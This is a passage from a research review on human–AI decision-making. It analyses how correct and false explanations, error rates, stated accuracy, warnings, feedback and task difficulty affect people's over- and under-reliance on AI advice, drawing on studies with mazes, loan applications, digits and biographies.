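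GPT-4o supplied the advice and explanations, and the team checked that all the advice was right. The experiment therefore covers only two of the four combinations of right or wrong advice with true or false explanations. To get false explanations, the team prompted the model to justify the right style with features of a different style. These features were visible in the photograph, so participants could not catch the mistake just by checking whether the building had them, but they could open a description of the three styles while they worked.

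| Group | Correct with help | Correct alone afterwards | Change from first test (points) | Score for written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 | 57.2% |
| AI-only advice | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 | 62.4% |
| Correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 | 60.0% |
| False explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 | 54.6% |

While they had the AI's help, people given false explanations were significantly less accurate than people given correct ones, by 6.5 points, but not significantly less accurate than people given advice without an explanation. They did much better than people without AI because the advice itself was always right. The gap between the two explanation groups means that some people rejected right advice they would probably have accepted with a better explanation.

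The evidence that false explanations left people worse at the task is weak. Afterwards, the group that had seen them scored 9 points lower than the group that had seen correct ones (p = 0.085). Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) counted this as support for their prediction in the earlier version of *Don't be Fooled*. In the journal version, they conclude that the data do not support the prediction, although the abstract still describes impaired knowledge of how to do the task.

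Most of that 9-point gap was there from the start. The group with correct explanations scored about 59% on the first test, while the group with false ones scored about 52%. The two groups improved by nearly the same amount, and the difference was far from significant. The team also points to the 22.7-point drop in accuracy in the false-explanation group when the help ended. But accuracy fell by 22.5 points in the group with AI-only advice, so losing advice that was always right is enough to explain the drop.

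The written descriptions are better evidence of harm. A language model scored them from 0 to 5 for correctness, in good agreement with two human coders, and the team converted the scores to percentages. People who saw false explanations scored 8 percentage points lower than those who got AI advice without explanations (p = 0.046). They also scored lower than people with correct explanations or no AI, but those differences could be due to chance. Some participants may have learned to recognise a style from the correct labels while picking up false ideas about what defines it.

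Sessions averaged about 15 minutes, so this experiment cannot show how long such ideas last. Participants in the false-explanation group saw 12 false explanations in a row, whereas a real system would probably mix true and false ones. An occasional false explanation might do less damage, or it might be harder to notice among the true ones.

### When explanation quality gives away the answer

Some experiments pair every right answer with a sound explanation and every wrong answer with a visibly faulty one. In a series of maze experiments, for example, the faulty explanations cross a wall. Participants can then find every mistake by checking the explanations for faults.

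Suppose the loan system is right about 80 of 100 applicants, and a participant can recognise every faulty explanation. She accepts the advice when the explanation is sound and chooses the other answer when it is faulty. The result depends on where the faulty explanations fall:

| Connection between advice and explanation | Right advice with a faulty explanation | Wrong advice with a faulty explanation | Her correct answers |
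|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100 |
| Strong | 8 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 |
| None | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 50 |

She would get 80 right by accepting all the advice. Her strategy improves on this only if more faulty explanations come with wrong advice than with right advice. Because right advice is four times as common, wrong advice has to be more than four times as likely to come with a faulty explanation. For a system that is right 95% of the time, it has to be more than 19 times as likely. As systems become more accurate, a faulty explanation becomes a worse reason to reject the advice, unless right advice almost never comes with one.

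In the bird experiment, half of the explanations were faulty whether the advice was right or wrong, so a fault was no clue to the answer. This is as artificial as perfectly pairing faulty explanations with wrong advice. For each type of explanation, Morrison and colleagues selected ten examples of each combination of right or wrong advice and correct or faulty explanation, so their results do not show how often a real system would produce each combination. Researchers could find out by counting the four combinations in a trained model's output before choosing cases for an experiment.

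Without those counts, a benefit found under perfect pairing is best treated as an upper limit. It shows that people can use a visible fault when the fault always means the advice is wrong, but not how often they would reject correct advice because of a bad explanation, which was the main harm to non-experts in the bird experiment.

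## Error rates and kinds of error

The models behind the bird and hotel-review experiments were both right about 86% of the time, but half the advice participants saw was wrong. A system's actual accuracy (how often it is right in ordinary use) can therefore differ from its experienced accuracy (how often it is right in the cases a participant sees). The stated accuracy, if researchers give one, may match either figure or neither.

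The accuracy participants experience can influence them only if they notice the system's mistakes. The loan participant gets no feedback on outcomes, so a system that was wrong about 40 of her 100 applicants might seem much like one that was wrong about 20. A participant who is told the correct answer after each case, or can see it for herself, soon learns roughly how often the system is wrong.

### How the error rate changes the value of an explanation

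Let *e* be the error rate, *C* the share of right advice that a participant accepts, and *O* the share of wrong advice that she accepts (her overreliance). When the advice is right, she gets the case right by accepting it. When the advice is wrong and there are only two possible answers, she gets the case right by rejecting it. Her final accuracy is therefore

(1 − *e*) × *C* + *e* × (1 − *O*)

In the loan session with 78 correct answers, the AI's error rate was 20%, and the participant accepted 90% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

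Now suppose that an explanation raises *C* by 5 percentage points and *O* by 15. It looks harmful, because overreliance rises three times as much as acceptance of right advice. Whether it lowers accuracy depends on how much of the advice is wrong:

| Error rate | Gain from accepting more right advice | Loss from accepting more wrong advice | Change in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 points | 1.5 points | +3 points |
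| 25% | 3.75 points | 3.75 points | 0 |
| 40% | 3 points | 6 points | −3 points |

The break-even error rate is the rise in *C* divided by the sum of the two rises, which here is 5/20, or 25%. Two teams could test this explanation, see the same behaviour from participants, and reach opposite conclusions about its effect on accuracy because one used a 10% error rate and the other used 40%.

The same calculation works on real results. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people accepted 3 points more right advice with ingredient lists than with similar meals, and 15 points more wrong advice. The break-even error rate is about 17%, though this is rough because the 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. A quarter of the advice in that experiment was wrong, so the calculation puts accuracy 1.5 points lower with ingredient lists than with similar meals. With a system that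 was wrong 5% of the time, it would be about 2 points higher. Explanations from Theta, the simulated chatbot, raised acceptance of right advice by 11 points and of wrong advice by about 5, so they would improve accuracy at any error rate below about 70%.

When errors are rare, catching them adds little to average accuracy. If 5% of the advice is wrong and a participant accepts 70% of that wrong advice, overreliance lowers her accuracy by only 3.5 percentage points. A warning that halved her overreliance would raise her accuracy by 1.75 points, but she would lose that gain if the warning also made her reject another 2% of the correct advice.

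Average accuracy weights all mistakes equally, though, and a bank may lose far more on a default than it would have earned on a good loan. The projections also assume that *C* and *O* stay the same when the error rate changes, but people may well accept advice more readily from a system that seldom fails. Researchers have to vary the error rate to find out whether they do.

### Mistakes that people can see for themselves

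*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies with error rates between 3% and 60%. The studies found that explanations affected only how people perceived the system's mistakes. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) describes in detail what appear to be two of the three studies, with 349 people recruited online.

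Participants looked at images of handwritten digits, each with the label a neural network had given it. Some also saw an example-based explanation, which was the three most similar images from the network's training data. For instance, when the network had read a 6 as a 0, the examples were zeros that looked like sixes. The other participants saw three unrelated digits, so that the two groups' screens looked alike. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each label was correct, but made no decisions. At the end, they answered questions about their trust in the system.

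The network was right about 99% of the time, so the researchers collected its mistakes over several runs and mixed them with correct labels to get the error rates they wanted. One experiment compared rates of 3%, 30% and 60%, and the other compared 4%, 12%, 20% and 28%.

People rated wrong labels as slightly more correct when they came with an explanation. On a five-point scale, the average rating was 1.82 with an explanation and 1.62 without one in the first experiment, and 1.40 and 1.24 in the second. Explanations made no significant difference to ratings of correct labels. Almost everyone can read digits, so people still recognised the mistakes, and a shift of about 0.2 is poor evidence that they would have followed the advice.

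The error rate had a larger effect on trust. In the first experiment, people trusted the system much less at a 30% error rate than at 3%, but about as much at 60% as at 30%. In the second, they rated the system as more correct overall at 4% than at any higher rate. An increase from 4% to 12% meant three mistakes in 25 images instead of one.

Explanations did not significantly change trust at any of these rates, including 3% and 4%. The group had earlier found the same at 20%, and suspected that people considered so many mistakes unacceptable whatever the explanation. The later results at low error rates count against that suspicion.

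Oddly, people who saw more mistakes judged each one less harshly, with average correctness ratings of 1.23 at an error rate of 3%, 1.93 at 30% and 1.99 at 60%. They may have grown more lenient as they saw more mistakes. But with 30 images, an error rate of 3% means one mistake per person, so a single glaring error could also explain the low average at that rate.

Ford and colleagues point out that people who read digits expertly may tolerate fewer errors than novices would. Ford and Keane later repeated the test with digits from an unfamiliar script, in *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022).

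### Reliability and outcome feedback

Mistakes about a stranger's income are much harder to spot than a misread 6, so Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave outcome feedback after every case in *The Impact of AI Transparency and Reliability on Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*. Their 54 participants, whose average age was about 23, judged whether people earned more than $50,000. Each participant made 20 decisions with each of three systems, which were right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time.

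One group saw only the advice. A second also saw charts for the two features that had mattered most, such as one showing the share of people at each level of education who earned more than $50,000. A third saw the charts and the system's confidence in its advice.

People agreed with the advice more often when the system was 90% accurate than at the two lower levels. The charts increased agreement only at 60%, where people with charts accepted significantly more right advice but not significantly more wrong advice. Adding the confidence score had no further effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that explaining an unreliable system can promote appropriate reliance without adding to overreliance. An explanation that did this would raise accuracy at any error rate. However, if participants were split evenly, each group had only 18 people, and each person saw 8 wrong recommendations at 60%, so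 the experiment could have missed a moderate rise in overreliance at that level. At 90%, each person saw only 2 wrong recommendations.

The team reports counts of decisions instead of shares, which makes the three accuracy levels hard to compare. A participant received 12 correct recommendations if the AI was 60% accurate and 18 if it was 90% accurate, so three mistaken rejections, for example, would be 25% of the correct recommendations at 60% but 17% at 90%. The number of correct recommendations that people rejected did not differ significantly between levels, so they probably rejected a smaller share at 90%. If so, *C* rises as errors become rarer, and projections that hold it constant will underestimate how accurate people are with a better system.

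In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) gave each participant only one of three AI assistants. They recruited 132 people online to sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. They trained one image-recognition model for different lengths of time to produce an assistant less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Participants had the assistant's help with 192 of the images and learned the correct answer after every image.

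People were more accurate with any of the three assistants than without help, and they gained more from the better ones. Even with the weakest assistant, people did better than either they or the assistant did alone. The team calculated an upper limit by counting an image as correct whenever either the person or the assistant was right, and participants came close to it, which is a much better result than most in the field.

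Tejeda Lemus and colleagues offer several reasons why participants did well with a weak assistant. People are expert at recognising everyday objects and know when they are unsure, the feedback taught them what the assistant could do, and having to rate their own confidence may have made them think harder. The display probably helped too. It shaded all 16 categories by the assistant's confidence, so one dark box meant high confidence and several pale ones meant low confidence. Every group could therefore see when the assistant was likely to be wrong. The experiment shows that people can use a weak assistant well under these favourable conditions, but not which of the conditions they need.

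### Telling people how accurate the system is

A designer who can't provide feedback can still state the system's accuracy. According to *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), the most direct test of this comes from Yin and colleagues (2019). Participants predicted whether people wanted to see their speed-dating partners again. Without a stated accuracy, their final answers agreed with the system's about 75% of the time. Agreement did not change when the stated accuracy was 60% or 70%, and it rose to about 80% when the stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. He and colleagues also report agreement of about 80% for a stated accuracy of 50%, so even that small rise is doubtful.

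An agreement rate of 80% is low for a system that is actually right 95% of the time. Rejecting too much advice limits accuracy, as Schoeffer and colleagues showed, and here the limit is 85%.

He and colleagues suspected that people might not understand what an accuracy figure means. They gave 281 people, recruited online, ten loan applications to approve or reject. Participants answered first and then saw the system's advice. One group saw only the advice, and another was also told that the system was 75% accurate. A third was given the figure with an analogy comparing the system's reliability to that of five-day weather forecasts or the AstraZeneca covid vaccine, or to the punctuality of French trains. The advice was right in 7 of the 10 cases, slightly less often than the stated 75%.

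| Information with the advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (87 people) | 54% |
| Stated accuracy of 75% (92 people) | 55% |
| Stated accuracy with an analogy (102 people) | 48% |

Neither the figure nor the analogies significantly changed how often people agreed with the advice or switched to it, but the analogies significantly lowered accuracy. He and colleagues suggest that the analogies reminded people that the system could fail, which made following it seem riskier than trusting their own judgement. One participant wrote that the weather forecast was usually wrong. But if people had become more cautious, they should have switched to the advice less often, and the drop in switching was not significant, so the cause remains unclear.

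All three groups would have scored 70% by accepting all the advice. He and colleagues attribute the groups' lower scores to underreliance by participants who overestimated their own skill, although they did not ask participants to estimate their performance. But only about half of the roughly 4.8 mistakes each participant made came from rejecting right advice, and the rest came from accepting wrong advice. Since 3 recommendations were wrong and 7 were right, participants accepted about 80% of the wrong advice but only about 66% of the right advice.

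The researchers had included many hard cases. In a pilot study, 20 people without advice got only 43% of these right, less than the 50% expected from guessing. Much of the apparent overreliance was therefore probably people sticking with their own wrong answers, as with Theta's trivia questions, and they did not necessarily find the wrong advice more persuasive.

In a second study, 248 people judged 12 applications, four with each of three analogies. They knew far more about weather forecasts than about French trains, but they relied on the advice to the same extent with all three analogies. A better analogy therefore probably would not have changed the first study's result.

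A stated accuracy figure may also lose its influence once people have evidence of their own. When Yin and colleagues showed participants their own accuracy and the system's midway through the experiment, the effect of stated accuracy disappeared. Papenmeier and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that observed accuracy affected reliance more than explanations did. Green and colleagues, however, found that people did not adjust their reliance to the accuracy they observed.

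### Warnings and inherited bias

A system that is 80% accurate has a 20% error rate, but people may respond differently to the two descriptions. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this with 175 people who classified images of fictitious tissue samples as healthy or diseased. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and participants judged which colour was more common. Before starting, one group read what percentage of the system's recommendations were wrong, another read what percentage were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy.

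People who read about the errors followed wrong advice less often than those who read about the accuracy. In earlier work by Kim and Song, both wordings made people less likely to accept advice than giving no figure, with no difference between the two. The loan study found that stating the accuracy had no effect. These experiments used very different tasks, and no simple rule about wording fits all the results.

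The system's mistakes in the tissue experiments were biased, always erring in the same direction. In a 2023 study by Vicente and Matute, people who had used a biased system went on making its mistakes after the help ended, even though the mistakes were noticeable and participants could do the task well alone. To measure this inherited bias in the new experiments, the researchers had participants classify 60 samples with the system and then 25 without it. Those who had read about the risk of error acquired less of the bias.

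In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased also reduced inherited bias. A third experiment, with 243 people, added a group that read the warning but never had the system's help. The warning again helped somewhat, but people who had used the system still made more mistakes than those who had worked alone.

These results may not apply where the system is better than its users. Someone who can count dark cells loses little by rejecting correct advice because she will usually reach the same answer herself, but a participant judging loans often won't. For the loan participant, a warning that lowered *O* by 15 points and *C* by 5 would have the opposite effects to those in the earlier table. It would lower her accuracy by 3 points at an error rate of 10% and raise it by 3 points at 40%.

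Vicente and Matute also tested whether the direction of the bias mattered. Dark cells indicated disease for half the participants and light cells did for the other half, so the same misreading of a sample was a false positive (a healthy patient diagnosed as ill) for one group and a false negative (an ill patient declared healthy) for the other. The type of error made no significant difference to how often participants followed the advice or to the effect of the warning. Doctors might still treat the two errors differently, because a missed disease and a false alarm have very different consequences for real patients, and the syndrome in the experiment was invented.

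### Mistakes in another task

Many systems do more than one job, and people may judge a system's advice on one task by its mistakes on another. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) tested this with 611 people who played farmers. Participants used sunshine, temperature and wind speed to predict how much water two fictional crops would need. For the easy crop, they received a hint that wind mattered a great deal and temperature did not. For the hard crop, they had to work out the pattern from 20 examples and 10 practice rounds, which also showed how accurate the system was.

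Participants then made ten predictions for each crop. Each time, they chose whether to use their own prediction or the system's, which they could not see. The experiment, which did not involve explanations, therefore measured delegation, meaning reliance on the system based on its record, rather than acceptance of specific advice.

The system made the best possible predictions for either both crops or only one. Its errors on a crop it predicted this well came from unpredictable random variation. In half the conditions this variation was small and occurred every time, and in the other half it was large and occurred one time in five. The table shows how often people delegated a crop that the system predicted as well as possible.

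| Crop | Random variation | System good at both crops | System poor at the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small, every time | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large, one time in five | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Small, every time | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Large, one time in five | 71% | 82% |

Almost everyone would have done best to delegate all of these predictions. But people delegated the easy crop 11 points less often when the system was poor at the hard crop, even though its predictions for the easy crop were just as good. Both tasks were about watering crops, so some participants may have formed a single opinion of the system's skill at irrigation.

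The results for the hard crop are less consistent. The difference was not significant with small variation, but with large variation people delegated the hard crop more when the system was poor at the easy one. Erlei and colleagues had not expected this result, and it needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it. Whether or not it is, an error rate measured on one task may not predict how people will treat the advice if the same system fails visibly at another.

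### Small, large and early mistakes

The farming experiment also compared small, constant errors with large, occasional ones. The average error was about the same in both cases, so any difference in behaviour would come from the pattern. When the system was good at both crops, participants delegated about as often with either pattern (46% and 52% for the easy crop, 78% and 71% for the hard one). But after the researchers adjusted for participants' numeracy and attitudes to risk, participants delegated the hard crop significantly more when the errors were small and constant.

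The reason seems to be how confident people were in their own predictions. For the hard crop, they rated their confidence at 2.08 out of 5 when the variation was small and constant, compared with 2.42 when it was large but occasional. In the second case, four out of five examples fitted the pattern exactly, so people could believe they had worked it out, even though their predictions were less accurate.

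When the system was poor at a crop, it added errors of its own, either constant, moderate ones or large ones that occurred half the time. On the easy crop, people who predicted better than the flawed system delegated 10% to 20% of the time, while those who predicted worse delegated about 55% of the time. On the hard crop, people delegated less to the flawed system whether or not they could predict better than it did. Without a rule for judging their own predictions, they could notice that the system was failing but couldn't tell whether it still predicted better than they did.

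The timing of mistakes also matters. Vicente and Matute cite researchers, including Nourani and colleagues (2021), who found that people were less inclined to follow a system's advice after seeing it fail at the start. An early mistake could protect people against later ones, but it could also put them off a good system. Two people who experience the same overall error rate may therefore behave differently if one sees three mistakes in the first five cases and the other sees none. Randomising the order of cases evens this out between groups if the groups are large enough.

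### From frequent mistakes to rare ones

A participant who sees 20 cases from a system with an error rate of 5% will see one mistake on average. If the mistakes fall at random, about 36% of participants will see none. A group of 100 people would give researchers about 100 chances to observe overreliance, and an estimated overreliance rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. At an error rate of 50%, the same group would provide about 1,000 chances.

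Results from experiments where the AI is often wrong probably don't apply unchanged to systems that are rarely wrong. Wang and colleagues' participants agreed with the advice more often when the system was 90% accurate, and Ford and colleagues' participants trusted the digit reader most at error rates of 3% and 4%. Both findings suggest that people check less and accept more when they rarely see the system fail. Neither study establishes how often people would accept a rare mistake, because Wang and colleagues' participants each saw only two wrong recommendations at the highest accuracy level, and Ford and colleagues' participants made no decisions.

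If the error rate for the loan participant fell from 20% to 5% and she still accepted 90% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice, she would be right 87% of the time. If she came to trust the system and accepted 97% of the right advice and 90% of the wrong advice, she would be right about 93% of the time. However, among 1,000 applicants, she would catch only 5 of the system's 50 mistakes instead of 15. An experiment in which half the advice was wrong would not show the gain in accuracy or the drop in the number of mistakes she caught.

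Researchers could measure how people respond to an unexpected mistake by giving them a long run of correct advice before the first wrong recommendation. Each participant would provide only one observation, because anyone who noticed the mistake would be more alert to the next. Such a study would need several hundred people per condition, or sessions much longer than the usual 15 to 30 cases.

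## Task difficulty and the effort of checking

A person can catch a wrong recommendation only by checking it, and checking takes more effort than accepting. The effort depends on the task and the explanation. One experiment found that explanations reduced overreliance only when the task was hard, and another found that they did so only when the task was easy. The two results are compatible because the researchers meant different things by "hard".

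### Complexity, difficulty and checking

Task complexity is a property of the task, such as the number of facts to consider, and is the same for everyone. Experienced difficulty is how hard a particular person finds the decision. A loan officer may find a long application easy, while a novice finds even a short one hard. The difficulty of checking is the effort it takes to tell whether someone else's answer is right. Lost keys are hard to find, but easy to check for once somebody points to them. A forecast of next year's rainfall takes a moment to make, but nobody can check it until the year is over.

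Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, measured complexity with three concepts from the researcher Robert Wood. They illustrate them with a task in which people predict whether a defendant will reoffend:

- Component complexity is the number of distinct pieces of information. The example has 8, made up of seven facts about the defendant and the system's prediction.
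- Coordinative complexity is the number of steps. The example has 3, because participants make a first prediction, look at the advice and make a final prediction.
- Dynamic complexity is how much the information or the steps change along the way. The example scores 0, but it would score higher if participants could choose whether to see the advice, since the number of steps would then vary.

A review of 127 articles on decisions made with AI, published between January 2019 and August 2022, named only three that had considered complexity when designing the task. In one, people working with a system became less accurate as they were shown more features. In another, people shown more features struggled to notice the system's errors. In the third, complexity made no difference to performance, apparently because participants learned the task as they went. About 68% of the studies reviewed did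 not state how much was at stake in the decision.

Wood's measures help describe a task but do not capture the effort of checking. Salimzadeh and colleagues count an explanation as additional information, so a list of important features adds 1 to component complexity and a counterfactual explanation adds 2. An explanation would therefore raise the task's complexity score even if it made a mistake obvious at a glance. They also count every case as at least one step. A quality-control task with 210 questions about drinking glasses scores 420 for coordinative complexity, although a long session doesn't make any single glass harder to judge.

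### The costs and benefits of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often accept wrong advice because checking it does not seem worth the trouble. Their argument has five steps:

1. Someone who receives advice can engage with the task or simply accept the advice. Engaging means either solving the task alone or checking the advice, with the help of an explanation if there is one.
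2. Engaging costs time and effort. Accepting costs almost nothing, but gives a wrong answer whenever the advice is wrong.
3. People weigh these costs and benefits, often without being aware of it, and choose whichever option seems the better bargain.
4. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only if it makes engaging much cheaper than it would otherwise be.
5. In most earlier experiments, explanations did not do this. For instance, estimating the calories in each ingredient that a system lists is about as much work as estimating the calories in the whole meal.

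A simple formula, which is not the team's own, makes the consequences easier to see. Let *e* be the error rate, *v* the value of a correct answer, *c* the cost of checking, and *q* the chance that checking wrong advice leads to the right answer. If we ignore the risk of wrongly rejecting good advice, checking is worthwhile when

*e* × *q* × *v* > *c*

Suppose 20% of the advice is wrong, checking always works, and a correct answer earns 50 cents. Checking is then worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a correct answer earns only 1 cent, checking is worth up to 0.2 cents. If a correct answer earns 50 cents but only 5% of the advice is wrong, checking is worth up to 2.5 cents. We would therefore expect people to check more accurate systems less, which fits the finding that people judging incomes agreed most often with the most accurate of three systems.

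### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument on 731 people recruited online. Participants saw a maze with a starting point and four exits, only one of which they could reach. A simulated system recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people had achieved alone in pilot studies. With four possible answers, someone guessing at random would match a wrong recommendation 25% of the time, compared with 50% in a yes-or-no task.

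The mazes were easy (10×10 squares), medium (25×25) or hard (50×50). The main explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the recommended exit, which went through a wall when the advice was wrong. Participants practised with outcome feedback, first alone and then with the system, but received no feedback during the main part and were never told how accurate the system was. Participants earned $4 for about 20 minutes, except when the team was testing the effect of money.

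| Study | Participants | What the team varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether there was a highlighted path | Paths reduced overreliance only in hard mazes |
| 2 | 340, including 170 from Study 1 | Highlighted or written path | Less overreliance with highlighted paths |
| 3 | 286, including 255 from Studies 1 and 2 | How clearly the path showed the mistake | Less overreliance when the mistake was clearer |
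| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Maze size, and highlighted or written path | People valued highlighted paths more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more than written paths |

In Study 1, people without explanations accepted far more wrong advice in medium mazes than in easy ones. As the team had predicted, highlighted paths made no clear difference in easy mazes, where people could find the exit about as quickly by themselves. The team had also predicted that paths would reduce overreliance in medium mazes, but the data showed a clear reduction only in hard mazes. In an additional analysis, paths also made people more accurate in hard mazes.

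The contrast between medium and hard mazes is less certain than it looks. On the statistical model's scale, which is not in percentage points, paths reduced overreliance by 0.9 in medium mazes (95% interval −0.3 to 2.1) and by 1.7 in hard ones (0.9 to 2.8). These intervals overlap a good deal, so paths may have helped in medium mazes too. Half of the participants solved 30 easy and medium mazes, and the other half solved 15 hard ones, only 3 of which came with wrong advice. Any comparison between hard mazes and the rest therefore also compares different people and sessions of different lengths. The finding that paths help in hard mazes does not have this problem, because it compares 85 people with paths and 85 without on the same task. Study 4 repeated this finding with new participants.

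In Study 2, another 170 people received the path in words ("left, up, right") and had to trace it through the maze step by step. They accepted more wrong advice than people with highlighted paths, in both medium and hard mazes, and did no better than people with no explanation. Both kinds of path contain the same information, so the difference probably comes from the effort of using it. The written paths did not make overreliance worse, whereas fluent paragraphs from a language model can make wrong advice more persuasive.

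Study 3 tested two more displays in hard mazes, one in which the path stopped where it hit a wall and one in which it turned blue beyond the wall. None of the 15 people who saw the blue display accepted wrong advice, but they received only about 45 wrong recommendations in total, so the true rate of overreliance could still be as high as 6% or 7%. Blue also appeared only when the advice was wrong, so it acted as an alarm. Software that can detect when a path crosses a wall could discard the path and look for another without involving a person. The result shows that people reject advice when they know it is wrong, but most real systems cannot mark their own mistakes this way.

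Study 4 is one of the few direct tests of how pay affects reliance. All participants solved hard mazes, earning 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted wrong advice less often when they could earn more. This supports the idea that some of the overreliance in crowdsourced experiments comes from participants who have little reason to try. But because each person experienced both rates, the low rate may have seemed worse by comparison. The effect might be smaller if each person earned only one rate.

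Study 5 measured how much people valued an explanation. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the system's advice for 100 credits and solving one with advice and a path for fewer credits. The second option started at 50 credits. If a participant took it, the next offer was lower, and if she refused, it was higher. After five choices, the gap between the final offer and 100 credits gave the value she placed on the path. People valued highlighted paths about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 credits more than written paths. In the medium mazes, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so people gave up roughly 2 cents more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

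People would pay for highlighted paths even in medium mazes, where the paths had not clearly reduced overreliance. They may have valued the paths for reasons other than catching mistakes, since a path also saves effort when the advice is right, as it was four times out of five in these experiments.

Before choosing mazes, the team registered plans for two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the supporting words highlighted. They expected explanations to help in a harder version, with five paragraphs instead of one, but stopped early when no large effect appeared and did not publish the figures. They suspect that five paragraphs were still easy to skim, and at least 24 of 74 participants in the harder condition said that they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text. The team may be right, but the evidence for their theory comes from a task chosen after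 another had failed to support it, so the theory needs testing on tasks that people do outside a laboratory.

### What a check can prove

If a highlighted path runs from the start to the exit without crossing a wall, the advice is certainly right, whatever the system's accuracy and however it found the path. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation can help a person and a system do better together than either would alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Whether the explanation faithfully describes the system's reasoning is largely irrelevant to this purpose, though it may matter to a developer looking for faults.

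They compare mazes to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring may require trying an enormous number of combinations, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once.

Checking the system's paths could help a person considerably. Suppose she solves 83.5% of mazes alone and the system is right about 80% of the time, as in the pilot studies and main experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues. If she checks every path correctly and solves a maze herself only when the path fails, she will be right in 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.835 = 96.7% of cases, assuming the mazes the system gets wrong are no harder for her than the others. She will also have to solve only one maze in five.

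Participants can't verify a loan forecast the way they can verify the unbroken path. They can check that the applicant paid late twice, and even that the system gave this a lot of weight, but the applicant may still repay.

| Task and explanation | What the person can check | What the check establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with a highlighted path | Whether the path crosses a wall | An unbroken path proves the advice right |
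| Maze with a written path | The same, but only by tracing each step | The same, with much more effort |
| Factual question with a quoted passage | Whether the passage gives that answer | The advice is right if the source is reliable |
| Loan forecast with feature bars | Whether the facts are true and seem relevant | The reasons are sensible, but the forecast may still be wrong |

Even in a maze, where a valid path proves that the recommended exit is right, a path that crosses a wall shows only that the explanation is faulty. A different path could still lead to that exit. Vasconcelos and colleagues removed this possibility by showing broken paths only with wrong answers.

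To support their argument, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation did not allow verification in 24 of them. In 21 of these 24, people with explanations did not achieve human–AI synergy, which means outperforming both the person alone and the system alone. In the other 3, advice with a confidence score worked as well without an explanation. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in the remaining 5 results, including the mazes, and people achieved synergy in all 5.

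The pattern is striking, but it is not independent evidence, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. They also describe verification as a matter of degree, which leaves room for judgement in borderline cases. Chen and colleagues' small experiment fits the pattern poorly. Its participants achieved synergy with example-based explanations, although seeing a system fail on two similar people only suggests that its advice is wrong. A strong sign of error may therefore be enough for synergy.

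People don't always verify an answer, even when they can. Pafla and colleagues' participants had the relevant passage in front of them and still missed about half of the wrong answers. The maze results suggest that a check has to take little effort as well as be conclusive.

### When the choice itself is hard

A large maze takes patience to solve, but the answer is clear once found. Many decisions are instead hard because several answers seem plausible and more work may not settle which is right. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) call this decision difficulty and studied it in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*.

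The 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from a list of five, such as physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone labelled 9 biographies alone and then 19 more with advice from a trained model, which was wrong on 5 of them. About half of the participants also saw the words that had counted most for or against the advice. The team had first tested the biographies on volunteers and, among the wrong recommendations, kept only those that most volunteers disagreed with, so that accepting one would usually be a sign of overreliance.

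The team measured the difficulty of each biography by how much people disagreed about it without advice:

difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most common answer − 0.2) / 0.8

Difficulty is 0 if everyone chooses the same profession, 0.5 if 60% choose the most common answer, and 1 if answers are spread evenly over all five professions, with 20% each. The measure does not depend on whether the most common answer is right, so a biography that leads everyone to the same wrong answer counts as easy.

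People accepted much more wrong advice when the decision was hard. On the easy biographies, highlighted words reduced overreliance, but the benefit shrank as difficulty rose and disappeared on the hardest ones. Zhang and colleagues had expected highlighting to have no effect on easy decisions and to increase overreliance on hard ones. They suggest that people need to be confident of the answer to judge the highlighted words, because otherwise they have nothing to compare the words with.

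This can be reconciled with the maze experiments, where explanations helped most in the hardest condition. Showing the path through a large maze removes the work that makes the maze hard, but highlighting words in an ambiguous biography leaves the reader as unsure as before, because a word like "patients" fits a physician, a surgeon and a psychologist. In terms of the formula, the path lowers *c*, the effort of checking, while an ambiguous biography has a low *q*, the chance that checking leads to the right answer.

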